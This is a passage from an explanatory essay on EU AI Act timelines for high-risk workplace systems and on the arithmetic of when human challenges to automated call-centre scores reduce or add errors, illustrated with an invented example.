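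*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed when the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. It also amended two other regulations, but not the GDPR. It came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply on 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 will now apply to recruitment and workplace systems from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

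The regulation did not change Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the article has no practical effect yet because, according to a working paper from the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. For workplace systems, that will also be in December 2027.

Many systems may remain exempt even after the new dates. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* exempts high-risk systems already in use before those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private call centre that installed its software in 2026 and left the design alone could therefore keep using it without having to give Sam an explanation under Article 86.

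Both rights also help Sam only if he uses them, and he is unlikely to ask for an explanation or contest the decision if he thinks he deserved a 2. Neither Article 22(3) nor Article 86 specifies who must prove that a score is right or wrong, although the burden of proof caused much of the harm in Horizon and Robodebt.

### More challenges mean more mistaken ones

The main objection to all these remedies is that most scores may be right, so people who question more of them will often be wrong. In the invented example, if Nadia overruled the software every time she disagreed with it, she would correct 40 errors in 1,000 calls but introduce 190 new ones, raising the total from 50 to 200. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt also cite research in which human intervention made automated decisions less accurate.

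People also challenge scores for reasons other than errors. The managers in the UNSW experiment avoided low ratings to protect relationships, and Sam would rather have a 4 than a 2 whether or not he earned it. If people question only low scores, corrections will only raise scores, and undeserved high scores will stay.

The best reply is that questioning a score need not change it. Nadia's flag can lead to a second check by someone who has more time, more evidence or more skill. Suppose the second reviewer is right 95% of the time, whatever mistakes Nadia and the software have made. Of the 230 disputed marks, this reviewer corrects 38 wrong ones and spoils about 10 right ones, which reduces the total number of errors from 50 to about 22. More generally, checking challenged scores makes them more accurate when:

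share of challenged scores that are wrong > second reviewer's error rate

Here 17% of the challenged marks are wrong and the second reviewer errs on 5%, so the checks help. If the second reviewer is no better than Nadia and errs on 20%, the checks correct 32 wrong marks but make 38 correct ones wrong, which is slightly worse than not checking. An organisation that invites more challenges therefore has to make sure that the people who settle them make few errors.

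If appeals became easier, people with weaker cases would also appeal and the success rate would fall. But even if only 30% of appeals were justified, a reviewer who was right 95% of the time would still correct far more scores than they spoiled, so a lower success rate would not prove that people were wasting the employer's time.

When reviewers are scarce, mistaken challenges delay the justified ones. Asking people how sure they are could help. If Nadia marks the disagreements where the call was clear to her, the second reviewer can start with those. Few of those checks would be wasted, because when she and the software disagree about a clear call, the software is usually wrong.
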